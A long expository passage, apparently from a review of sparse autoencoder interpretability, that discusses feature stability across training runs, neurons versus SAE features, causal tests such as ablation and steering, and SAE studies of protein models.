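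In GPT-2, features tended to reduce the error if their cosine similarity to the closest match in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. For Gemma, Leask and colleagues put the cut-off at 0.4. Most of the stability studies use a fixed threshold of 0.7, so they may count some features as different in one network that would count as the same in another.

To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the dictionary directions of the first. It split an "Einstein" feature into interpretable parts, including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts resembled features in smaller dictionaries. Leask and colleagues conclude that training ever larger SAEs is unlikely to produce a canonical set of features, and that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit their task.

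The evidence that the dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that their features are not atomic. Absorption could give an "Einstein" feature a direction that includes "scientist", because texts about Einstein are nearly always about a scientist. The feature would then break into nameable parts even if the network had a separate direction for Einstein. A meta-SAE is also trained to find sparse parts, and the sparsest parts can be the wrong ones, as in the case of the colours and shapes.

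### A theory that predicts shared features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg draw a more optimistic conclusion. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ directions, called atoms, from a fixed list. If inputs combine the atoms in every possible way, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer active features. Any smaller dictionary that describes them all must sometimes use at least twice as many.

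Actual dictionaries are too small to hold every atom, and they only approximate the activations. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg therefore prove a recovery principle for imperfect dictionaries. Number the atoms from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the probability that atom $i$ is active. A well-trained dictionary of $m$ features recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant. The sum is the total frequency of all the atoms that the dictionary has no room for. As the dictionary grows, this sum shrinks, so the dictionary adds rarer atoms while keeping the common ones. The researchers tested three predictions on two large embedding models, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features.

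| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Many features of a small dictionary reappear in every larger one | About 70% of features in dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in all five larger sizes |
| Dictionaries trained on different texts share features | 26–59% shared between pairs of datasets, against at most 15% for PCA |
| Large dictionaries recover both broad and narrow concepts | For first letters, places and species, average recovery was best at 65,536 or 131,072 features |

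PCA has no random start, so it gives the same answer every time on the same data and would score perfectly in a test like Paulo and Belrose's. But its directions changed almost completely when the texts did, while many SAE features did not. Agreement between datasets is therefore better evidence than agreement between random starts.

The theory sets only a lower bound on how many features should persist. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank and $C$ is 1, the principle guarantees only about 64 atoms in a dictionary of 4,096, whereas nearly 3,000 features persisted. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg acknowledge that their bound is loose, but the result would still have been consistent with it if far fewer features had persisted.

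Their treatment of absorption also assumes that a narrow concept can be more strongly active than the broad one that contains it. For example, if "starts with L" has strength 1 and "lion" has strength 2, a "lion" feature that included both directions equally would add too much of "starts with L", and the general feature would need a value of −1 to compensate. SAE features can't be negative, so absorption can't give an exact reconstruction in this case. If the narrow concept is never the stronger one, training can still favor absorption.

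The predictions might also hold for features that come from the texts rather than the network. Heap and colleagues found that randomised networks yield features for particular words, and the same words are common in most datasets. Repeating the tests on a randomised embedding model would show how much of the agreement depends on what the model learned.

Leask and colleagues described features of large dictionaries as mixtures of smaller dictionaries' features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg did the reverse. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, one feature was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. They described it as a mixture of features from their largest dictionary, using those features as stand-ins for atoms. Because researchers have succeeded in both directions, writing a feature as a mixture of others does not show which of them are basic.

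### How much more data helps

More training data makes an SAE's features more reproducible even after it stops improving reconstruction much, so good reconstruction is no reason to think the features have settled. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference at 25 million tokens and only modestly worse at 5 million. But for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million.

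Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict, without training more SAEs, which features would reappear in other runs. They trained three SAEs with 8,192 features each on Pythia-70M, from different random starts. They called a feature stable if its direction had a close match in both of the other SAEs, and unstable if it had no close match in either.

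Features in crowded parts of the dictionary, where many others point in similar directions, were more stable than features in less crowded parts. The researchers had expected the reverse, because there would be many ways to divide up a crowded region. Crowding alone separated stable from unstable features with an AUC of 0.82, and six simple measurements together reached 0.87. Using only how often a feature was active gave an AUC of 0.61.

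Crowding could have made matches easier to find by chance. To check, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one dictionary, which kept its crowding but destroyed any real correspondence with the other. No feature then had a match above 0.7. Matched features were also active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the next-closest feature in the other dictionary showed almost no correlation. One possible explanation is that important concepts get many related features in every run, whereas isolated features more often result from the random initialization.

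The number of active features mattered even more. With 64 active features, about 64% were stable, but with 256, only 3% were, or 16% after excluding features that were rarely or never active. The layer has 512 dimensions, so at most 512 directions can be independent. Hillar and Sommer's first condition therefore can't hold with more than 256 active features, and 256 is at the limit. This may partly explain the drop in stability, though most of the features in that SAE were also dead, which suggests that training had gone wrong.

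In the results for the letter A, allowing more active features stopped a general feature from splitting. In these TopK SAEs, however, it made features less likely to reappear in another run, so a researcher choosing the number of active features has to consider both problems.

### Artefacts, samples or different axes

Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features the network uses. On the strictest version of this view, features that do not reappear in other runs are artefacts of random initialisation. This interpretation fits the finding that overlap fell as dictionaries grew. It also fits work by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who, according to Ghosh and colleagues, found that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction.

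The alternative is that the network has far more features than one dictionary can hold, and each run finds the common ones plus a sample of the rest. This would explain why some features with good labels appear in only one run. The Pythia results fit a simple model in which about 38% of features reappear every time and the others each have a 7% chance of reappearing in any given run. If those others are random draws from a larger set, a rough estimate of that set's size is nearly 300,000 features, about nine times the size of the dictionary.

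On this view, dictionaries should agree more as they approach the size of the full set, but Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agreed less. However, they didn't train the larger dictionaries on more data, and rare features need more data to be learned well. Their curve for the nine runs also seemed to level off above zero, which suggests that some features would never reappear however many SAEs they trained. That would be hard to explain by sampling unless the full set is enormous.

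Gerasimov and colleagues found a third possibility, that unstable features lie in small subspaces which do reappear. Different runs would then describe the same part of the activation using different axes. For example, suppose one run finds the three axes of an ordinary three-dimensional space and another finds

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1)$$

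These directions are also at right angles to one another and span the same space. But the highest cosine between directions from different runs is 0.67, so all three would count as unshared at a threshold of 0.7. A researcher could trust the space but not the individual features in it, as with the pieces of the weekday circle. Lim and colleagues' results suggest this doesn't explain the stable features, since their matches were active on the same tokens.

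Stitching, in which a researcher adds a feature found in only one run to the dictionary from another, could help decide between these explanations. If the feature carries information that the other run missed, reconstruction should improve. If the other run had already described the same subspace with different axes, adding the feature should make reconstruction worse. An artefact of the random start should not improve reconstruction either. It would be best to repeat the test with a larger dictionary and check whether the feature appears there.

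A feature's absence from one dictionary is very weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. This matters more to someone trying to rule out a dangerous concept than to someone looking for hypotheses about headlines, who loses only the ideas the dictionary missed.

In 2025 Song and colleagues argued that interpretability research should make consistency between runs a priority. Their case is strong when a claim is about a particular feature, because without consistency nobody else can find that feature. But an average consistency score can hide unstable features. Lim and colleagues' dictionaries had an average best match of 0.79, although about a third of the features did not meet their standard for stability. Researchers can also raise consistency without learning anything more about the network, by starting every SAE from the same weights or by using PCA. A good consistency test would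 therefore vary the data as well as the random start.

### Whether neurons are the better unit

Everyone who studies a given network finds the same neurons, but researchers turned to SAEs because most neurons seemed to have several unrelated meanings. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that this was largely a mistake. He had earlier helped make the case for polysemantic neurons.

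The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron is also active on pool tables, but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This supports the new label well, because no one would have predicted the pool tables from "cats and cars".

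Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows related offshoots during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated the share of neuron poles with one main job. (A pole is one side of a neuron's range, positive or negative.)

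| Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

OpenAI's 2023 project, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that comparing this with the 90% figure is unfair because the network and the method both changed. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata now finds that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same GPT-2 model have one main meaning. Better tools and a looser standard could both have contributed to the rise from 1.7%.

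Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The "do it yourself" neuron illustrates the dispute. Its history explains why it responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself", but the two inputs share no obvious property that would help someone predict what else it responds to. Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation one includes, and he warns against treating them as precise.

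Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) put more weight on prediction in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied another Qwen model and set the weakest 92% of its neuron activations to zero on each input. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so the model relies mostly on strong activations. Using descriptions written by AI agents, a language model could then predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be strongly active in a passage, with random text as the comparison. This test has the same weakness as label scores for SAE features, since random text rarely contains the hard cases. In a more demanding test, using the descriptions to simulate a neuron token by token repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

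In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled from Llama-3.1-8B, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still mean different things on different inputs. One neuron added "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Whether that counts as one meaning depends on whether the neuron's role is to produce the word or to identify the person. Shone and Dunlap also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a readable neuron is rarely a complete explanation.

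Nanda raises a related worry in Hindustan Times about completeness. A neuron that detects pointed objects might also contribute to a dangerous plan when active together with another neuron, and labeling each neuron separately would not reveal this. SAE features have the same problem, and reconstruction errors make it worse.

The case for neurons also covers only part of a network, because the neurons in these studies are units inside particular components of each layer. Many SAEs are trained instead on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Its individual numbers have no special status and usually no clear meaning. If neurons had single meanings, the argument that SAEs are needed to untangle them would be weaker, but interpreting the residual stream would still require choosing a set of directions.

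## Whether the network uses the feature

A feature can reappear in every training run and outperform every null comparison without affecting the network's output. Activations contain far more information than the later layers need, and an SAE is trained to reconstruct all of it. To find out whether the network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and measure the effect on the output.

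### Information that BERT has but doesn't need

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran a clear early test on Google's language model BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe to tell from BERT's final activations whether a word begins a phrase, as "the" does in "the old house". The probe was right 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. To delete this information, they removed the directions the probe used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process until no linear probe did better than about 59%. They removed 36 directions in total. BERT's accuracy at predicting words was 94.0% before the deletion and 94.2% after.

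A probe could also identify parts of speech, with 92% accuracy. Deleting that information cut BERT's word accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Both probes had been accurate, so probe accuracy didn't show that BERT needed parts of speech but not the other property.

The phrase result covers only the last layer, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. BERT's input also included the words it was predicting. When the researchers hid those words, deleting information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and deleting information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, while random deletions lowered it by less than half a point.

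A deletion can also remove too much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three grammatical properties. For two of them, the original method did less damage than the same number of random deletions, so the damage was no evidence that BERT used the property. Removing detailed parts of speech, for example, took 765 deletions in activations of only 768 numbers. A newer method needed only 45 and cut word accuracy to 65%, while 45 random deletions left it at 94%, so the original conclusion about parts of speech holds up. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues lacked the data to retest phrase boundaries, but deleting those hadn't made BERT worse, as removing too much would have.

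### What an ablation changes

An experiment on a single SAE feature works in a similar way. The researcher runs the network on a prompt up to the SAE's layer, edits the activation $x$, and lets the later layers run as usual:

$$x' = x + (v - z_i)\,d_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature's value, $d_i$ is the direction it adds, and $v$ is the new value. Ablation sets $v$ to zero, and steering usually sets it to a high value. The prompt, the network's weights and the other features' contributions at that layer stay the same.

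This formula also keeps the error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. Some experiments instead pass on only the reconstruction, which changes the network's output even when no feature is edited. In the earlier example of a citation in Korean text, the SAE missed the Korean and rebuilt (1.5, 0.87) as (1.5, 0), leaving an error of (0, 0.87). If the researcher ablates "citation" and keeps the error, the activation becomes (0, 0.87), which still points mostly in the Korean direction. If they drop the error, the activation becomes (0, 0), which removes the Korean too, and they might wrongly attribute that loss to ablating the citation feature.

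Keeping the error has a drawback too, because later layers can still get the Korean from it. Ablating "Korean text" does nothing on this input, since the feature's value is already zero. In other cases, later layers may compensate for the loss, or another feature may carry the same information. An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use a concept.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used ablation in *Decodability is Not Causality* to compare what a probe uses with what the network uses. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, and took an existing probe that detects from the activations whether a statement is true. They ranked 16,384 SAE features twice, first by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and then by how much a small change in the feature affected the model's answer. Only 12 features were in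 the top 100 of both lists. They then ablated several sets of 16 features.

| Features ablated | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Top of the probe list | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Top of the sensitivity list | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Largest contribution to the probe's score on these prompts | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

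Ablating the top features on the probe list changed half as many answers as ablating the features high on both lists, although it removed more than twice as much of the activation. But the set that changed the most answers also came from the probe. The researchers had chosen its features by how active each one was as well as by its direction. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against ranking features by direction alone than against using probes.

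The ablations did not make the model more honest. In a run with 800 statements, they changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. That supports the claim that these features push the model towards answering "True", but doesn't show that they have anything to do with deception. The effects of ablating different features can also cancel out. Ablating the top 96 features shared by longer versions of the two lists changed 31% of answers, but ablating all 126 changed only 10%.

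### Pushing a feature beyond its normal range

Steering can produce effects that the network never produces on its own. Suppose a feature's value $z$ is between 0 and 4 on all natural text, and a later neuron outputs $\text{ReLU}(z - 5)$. The neuron outputs 0 on all such text, so ablating the feature has no effect through it. If a researcher sets $z$ to 10, the neuron outputs 5, and the model's behaviour may change completely. This shows only that the network responds to a value of $z$ that never occurs on natural text.

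The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration forced a feature to ten times its normal maximum, so its results may not show that the network uses the feature at normal activation levels. A high steering score in a benchmark shows that a feature is useful for control, not that the network uses it.

Combining values that each occur naturally can also produce an unnatural activation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of activations that fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 41% farther from the centre than any natural activation. They found that several standard interventions, and even plain SAE reconstructions, move activations away from their natural distribution. The shift is harmless if later layers don't respond to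 it, but misleading if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added such pathways to four language models to test how easily researchers could be misled. The planted units had thresholds just above any value the test prompts produced, so the models' answers stayed the same. In one task, the model had to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she", and Liu and Chen trained a search method to find a direction along which an intervention would switch the pronoun. For three of the four kinds of planted pathway, the pathway supplied most of the effect in 81–100% of the search's successes.

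Measuring how far the edited activation was from natural ones did not expose the false successes. On the pronoun task, two such measures did worse than guessing, with AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46. Keeping every later neuron within its natural range and checking whether the effect survived worked much better, though this often failed when the planted pathway stayed within those ranges.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons being outside their natural range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one setting, where the search could not use the directions that most obviously carried the answer. False successes of the kind this check can detect therefore seem uncommon in ordinary experiments. The risk is greater when researchers search for an intervention that works, which includes trying many SAE features and strengths and reporting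 the best one. SAE training itself has the advantage that it doesn't search for directions that change the output.

### Why a good score doesn't identify an effect

A causal effect is identified when the data and the assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Suppose features A and B have the same value on every natural text, and the probability of some answer rises with that value. One network uses A to produce the answer, and another uses B. On natural text, A has the same AUC, correlation with the answer and label score in both networks. No score computed from natural text can distinguish the two networks, so natural text alone does not identify A's effect on the answer. Setting A to zero does distinguish them, because it removes the answer in the first network and changes nothing in the second.

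An experiment can test whether the network uses a feature. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without an edit to the feature, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. The difference between the two outputs is the effect of that edit on that output for that prompt. To conclude that the network normally produces its answer through this feature, the researcher must also assume that the edit changed only what it was meant to change and left the activation in a state that the network could reach by itself. A later section discusses a proposal that papers should disclose such assumptions.

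Guo and colleagues, whose proof about natural text is discussed earlier, also measured how much this matters in practice. In an October 2026 study, they tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals, recalling birthplaces and doing simple sums. They used 7,063 prompts to find features associated with the right answer and another 1,755 to test the effect of changing those features while keeping the SAE's reconstruction error.

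For each feature they compared two predictions. One came from a probe, which measures how the answer's log-probability varies with the feature across prompts. The other, which they call the attribution, came from the network's gradient:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \cdot \nabla F\right]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the edit to the activation, and $\nabla F$ is the output's sensitivity to small changes in that activation. For an ablation at one token, $\Delta = -z_i d_i$, so the attribution depends on both how active the feature is and how strongly the output responds to its direction.

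| Model | Typical size of attribution, relative to the probe's prediction | Direction of ablation effect right: gradient | Direction right: probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

A typical feature had about a thirtieth of the effect that its association with the answer implied. When the researchers steered by a small step, the actual change matched the attribution almost exactly.

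The probes' results for direction look worse than chance, partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. Each probe used only the last token, and many features were active only on earlier tokens. This makes the test somewhat unfair to probes in general, but Guo and colleagues found that probes averaging over all tokens still overstated the effects. The Llama results are based on few features, including only 23 in the size comparison.

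In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature most strongly associated with the answer hardly changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so this feature had been suppressing the right answer. Guo and colleagues picked the example afterwards to illustrate the problem, so it can't be used to estimate how often such reversals happen.

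For every model and task, ablating features chosen by attribution also changed the output on new prompts more than ablating features chosen by correlation or by probe. Tiwari and colleagues ablated the features to which the output was most sensitive, and only 5.4% of answers changed. The two results are compatible because Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by sensitivity alone, and ablating a feature whose value is near zero has little effect, however sensitive the output is to it.

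Gradients describe small changes, so they are less reliable for predicting the effects of strong steering. When Guo and colleagues raised features by their normal maximum, the attribution nearly always had the right direction. At five times the maximum, it was off by more than half for most features, so effects at that strength have to be measured by experiment.

### Perfect matches that are never active

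A feature can have the right direction and still not be active when it should. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (July 2026) measures how often this happens in a toy network that compresses 32 artificial properties into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. It tests two TopK SAEs, a good one with four active features per input and a deliberately poor one with 13. It pairs each of the 22 properties with the closest feature, then ablates that feature on 500 inputs that contain only that property.

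In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 ablations (77%) had no effect, because the feature was never active when its property was present. Only one of these 17 features met the usual standard for recovery, a cosine of at least 0.90, although the paper's abstract describes them all as having met it. The other 16 were poor matches. The figures are fairer in a second run with stricter control of the computation, where 3 of 18 recovered features had no ablation effect in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 had none in the good one.

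Two of these cases were in the good SAE, and both had cosines above 0.999. The toy network had stored two properties in opposite directions along the same line, like +1 and −1. The SAE learned one feature for the line, and the scoring ignored signs, so the feature counted as a match for both properties. But an SAE feature's activation can't be negative, so the feature was active for only one of them. Keeping track of the sign would have revealed the problem without any experiment.

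Steering gave the opposite result. In the audit, setting one of these features to a negative value raised the missing property 310 times as much as it changed the other properties on average. The network did use the direction, but it was impossible to tell when from the SAE feature's activation. A feature like this would therefore be useless for monitoring, even though it would be excellent for steering.

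A toy result of this kind proves that a feature can be a near-perfect geometric match and still have no effect when ablated. It doesn't show how often this happens in language models, and the rates differed between two runs on the same toy network. The paper also tests 83 concepts on GPT-2. Seven of them passed a lower cosine standard of 0.5, and one of those seven had a feature that was never active. One in seven is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to nearly 60%.

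### A planned rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best causal evidence for named features, from experiments on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The experiments used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what the network's neurons compute instead of rebuilding activations. When given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

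The researchers had expected the model to improvise and choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggested a plan, and they tested it in several ways:

- **Changing the plan.** Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write towards "habit" instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed to fit.
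- **Changing the place.** They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature from another poem, at one token at a time. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.
- **Changing the poem.** They added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the second line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. A poem about moonlight, for example, ended with "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

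The place test is a strong control. Suppressing the "rabbit" features away from the line break could hardly have had an effect, because they are active only there, but adding "green" elsewhere could have. If adding "green" simply made that word more likely, adding it closer to the end of the line should have worked at least as well. The two added words also act as controls for each other, because a general disturbance wouldn't make the same poem end in "rabbit" when "rabbit" is added and in "green" when "green" is added.

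The evidence is weaker on what the model does when nobody intervenes. Lindsey and colleagues usually suppress features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which goes further than ablation. In another experiment, they report needing six times the normal activation to turn antonyms into synonyms, and Grant and colleagues cite multiples of up to 15. But the changes to the rest of the line make an artefact less likely, since a crude push towards a word wouldn't be expected to produce a sensible sentence leading up to it.

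It's also unclear how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the features. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are the successes. The "rabbit" label may also be slightly off, because one of the lines they list as a success for it ends with "hare".

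*What's the plan?* (2026) strengthens the general claim that language models plan rhymes. It steers many models at the end of a poem's first line, using the average difference in activations between two rhyme families, and finds that this changes the rhyme many tokens later. The method needs no SAE or transcoder, so the evidence for planning no longer depends on the features, though they were valuable for suggesting that the model had a plan and where to look for it.

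### What each experiment supports

Even a component that passes several causal tests may not do what its name suggests. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B involving attention heads, which move information between tokens. Removing five heads damaged the model's answers to sums with clock times. A probe could read the type of task from the heads' activations, and restoring one head's activation throughout the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. These results suggest, but do not establish, that this head carried the instruction to add or subtract.

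Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the answer that addition would give rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 when the copied activation came from a prompt that also asked for subtraction. The copy had moved general context, not the operation. None of the eight similar cases that Quirke lists transferred cleanly, though the operation could be stored somewhere that the tests didn't cover.

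The same distinctions apply to SAE features:

| Result | Control it needs | What it supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating the feature changes the output | Ablate other features that are equally active, and keep the SAE's error | The output on these prompts depends on the feature | What the feature means |
| Ablating it changes nothing | Check that it was active | The output on these prompts doesn't need the feature | Whether the network gets the concept from elsewhere |
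| Steering within the normal range changes the output as the name predicts | Push equally hard in other directions | The network responds to this direction in the way the name implies | How much it relies on the direction without steering |
| Steering far above the normal range does so | The same, plus a check for unusual activity in later layers | Someone can control the output this way | Whether the network ever does this by itself |
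| Copying the feature's value into another prompt carries the named content with it | Copy from prompts with the same answer or the same operation | The feature has the same role in both prompts | Whether it does in other kinds of prompt |

The test a researcher needs depends on the claim. Explaining why a model gave a particular answer requires ablating the feature on that prompt, starting from its natural value. Researchers who want to control a model need to test steering at the strength they intend to use, and it matters much less whether the network would ever produce that activation on its own.

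## From a feature in a model to a fact about nature

A feature can pass every causal test on a protein model and still mislead people about proteins, because the model may be wrong. *PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) trained an SAE on Boltz-2, which predicts how proteins fold and how tightly small molecules bind to them. Just 291 of the 16,384 features accounted for about half of the variance in the binding strengths that Boltz-2 predicted. The analysis did not use measured binding strengths, so wherever Boltz-2 is wrong about a molecule, the features help explain an incorrect prediction.

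Even in an accurate protein language model, a feature labeled with a function may instead track common ancestry. The model learns by predicting hidden amino acids in natural sequences, and related proteins inherit many of the same stretches.

Claims about nature need external validation, a check against measurements that neither the network nor the SAE was trained on. Comparing features with existing labels is a first step.

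| Evidence, from weakest to strongest | Example | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The feature matches known annotations | It is active on binding sites listed in a database | Whether it reveals anything new |
| It recovers a fact missing from the labels | It is active on an unlabelled site that another source confirms | Whether an ordinary search would have found the fact |
| It predicts a measurement that played no part in training | Mutations that silence it damage the protein in laboratory data | Whether a simpler method predicts as well |
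| A claim drawn from it survives a new experiment | Changing the site stops the protein from binding | Whether the claim holds in other proteins or conditions |

The evidence gets stronger down the table because the result depends less on people who already knew the answer.

### Features that match the databases

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on a small version of the protein language model ESM-2. Each of its six layers has 320 neurons, and each SAE had 10,240 features. They compared both with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of expert annotations on proteins. A feature or neuron counted as a match if its F1 score with a concept was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. In the best layers, 2,548 features matched a concept, compared with 46 neurons. (*From conservation scores to language models*, a later review, gives 2,309 features.)

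Much of this gap comes from the size of the dictionary, which has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. About 25% of the features matched a concept, compared with 14% of the neurons. The number of different concepts matched is more informative. Features matched 143 and neurons matched 15, although a larger dictionary also has more chances to match each concept.

Simon and Zou used a generous scoring rule, which counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it. One feature gets a perfect score under this rule although it is active on just two positions in a type of enzyme domain that is hundreds of amino acids long. It covers 1.1% of the labelled amino acids, so scoring each amino acid separately would give an F1 of about 0.02. The rule is reasonable for a feature that marks a key position, but the domain's name is then much too broad a label for the feature.

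Their null comparison is more convincing. They shuffled ESM-2's weights, trained new SAEs on the shuffled model, and found no features that matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Hundreds of features still matched single amino acids, much as SAEs on randomised language models find features for single words. The more complex biological features therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned.

Onkar Gujral, Bonnie Berger and colleagues published a similar study in 2025. According to The Scientist's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*, they had the language model Claude add annotations such as a protein's name, family and related pathways. The study's senior author told MIT News that features like these could reveal new biology. But labels built from existing knowledge can only show that a feature matches what is already known.

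A label can also be only partly right. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) splits the labels of 17 features from a structure-prediction model into two claims each, one about the amino acid and one about its surroundings. For "zinc-binding histidines and cysteines", the paper tests whether the feature activates more on zinc-binding histidines and cysteines than on other ones. All 17 claims about the amino acid held, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about the surroundings did. Some of the other five may have failed for lack of data.

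One successful feature picks out the histidine in a three-letter motif found in kinases, a large family of enzymes. It was active on 9 of the 23 copies of this motif in the data. This feature and four zinc features had only poor matches in SAEs trained from other random starts, so a stability filter would have removed them. Some features that appear in only one run evidently match real biochemistry.

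Databases also limit what this kind of evidence can show. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main catalogue of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025, so a feature that matches none of them could be either a discovery or noise.

### Labels that were missing from Swiss-Prot

Simon and Zou looked at cases where a feature seemed to be wrong. One feature is active on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a motif found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. A second database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for the remaining protein. Another feature led them to a protein that lacked a Swiss-Prot label for a protein-cutting domain, but had one in InterPro.

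These recoveries are real but modest. InterPro finds most motifs and domains by comparing sequences with known families, so its confirmation is another inference from sequence, not a laboratory result. An ordinary sequence search could therefore have filled both gaps. Two successes also don't establish a success rate. To measure it, a researcher could delete a random tenth of the labels, count how many the features restore and how many wrong labels they produce, and run a sequence search on the same task.

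### Features against the original activations

In language models, probes on SAE features mostly lost to probes on the original activations. Protein models have been kinder to SAEs. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, trained linear probes on both, using a larger ESM-2 model and four tasks:

- whether each amino acid is part of a helix, a strand or neither
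- where in the cell a protein ends up
- how much heat it tolerates
- whether hamster cells, which drug makers use as protein factories, can produce it.

The two kinds of probe performed about equally well at every layer, except that the SAE probe did better on helices and strands in most layers. A small neural network trained on the activations would have been a stronger baseline.

The SAE probes were also easier to learn from. For proteins found in the cell nucleus, the features with the most weight included one for a known signal that directs proteins there. The signal consists of two clusters of positively charged amino acids separated by a gap of variable length. Adams and colleagues point out that this would have been a strong hypothesis if nobody had known about the signal. The method also turned up misleading cues. In an early layer, the top feature for disordered regions just marked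 the start of the protein, where such regions are common.

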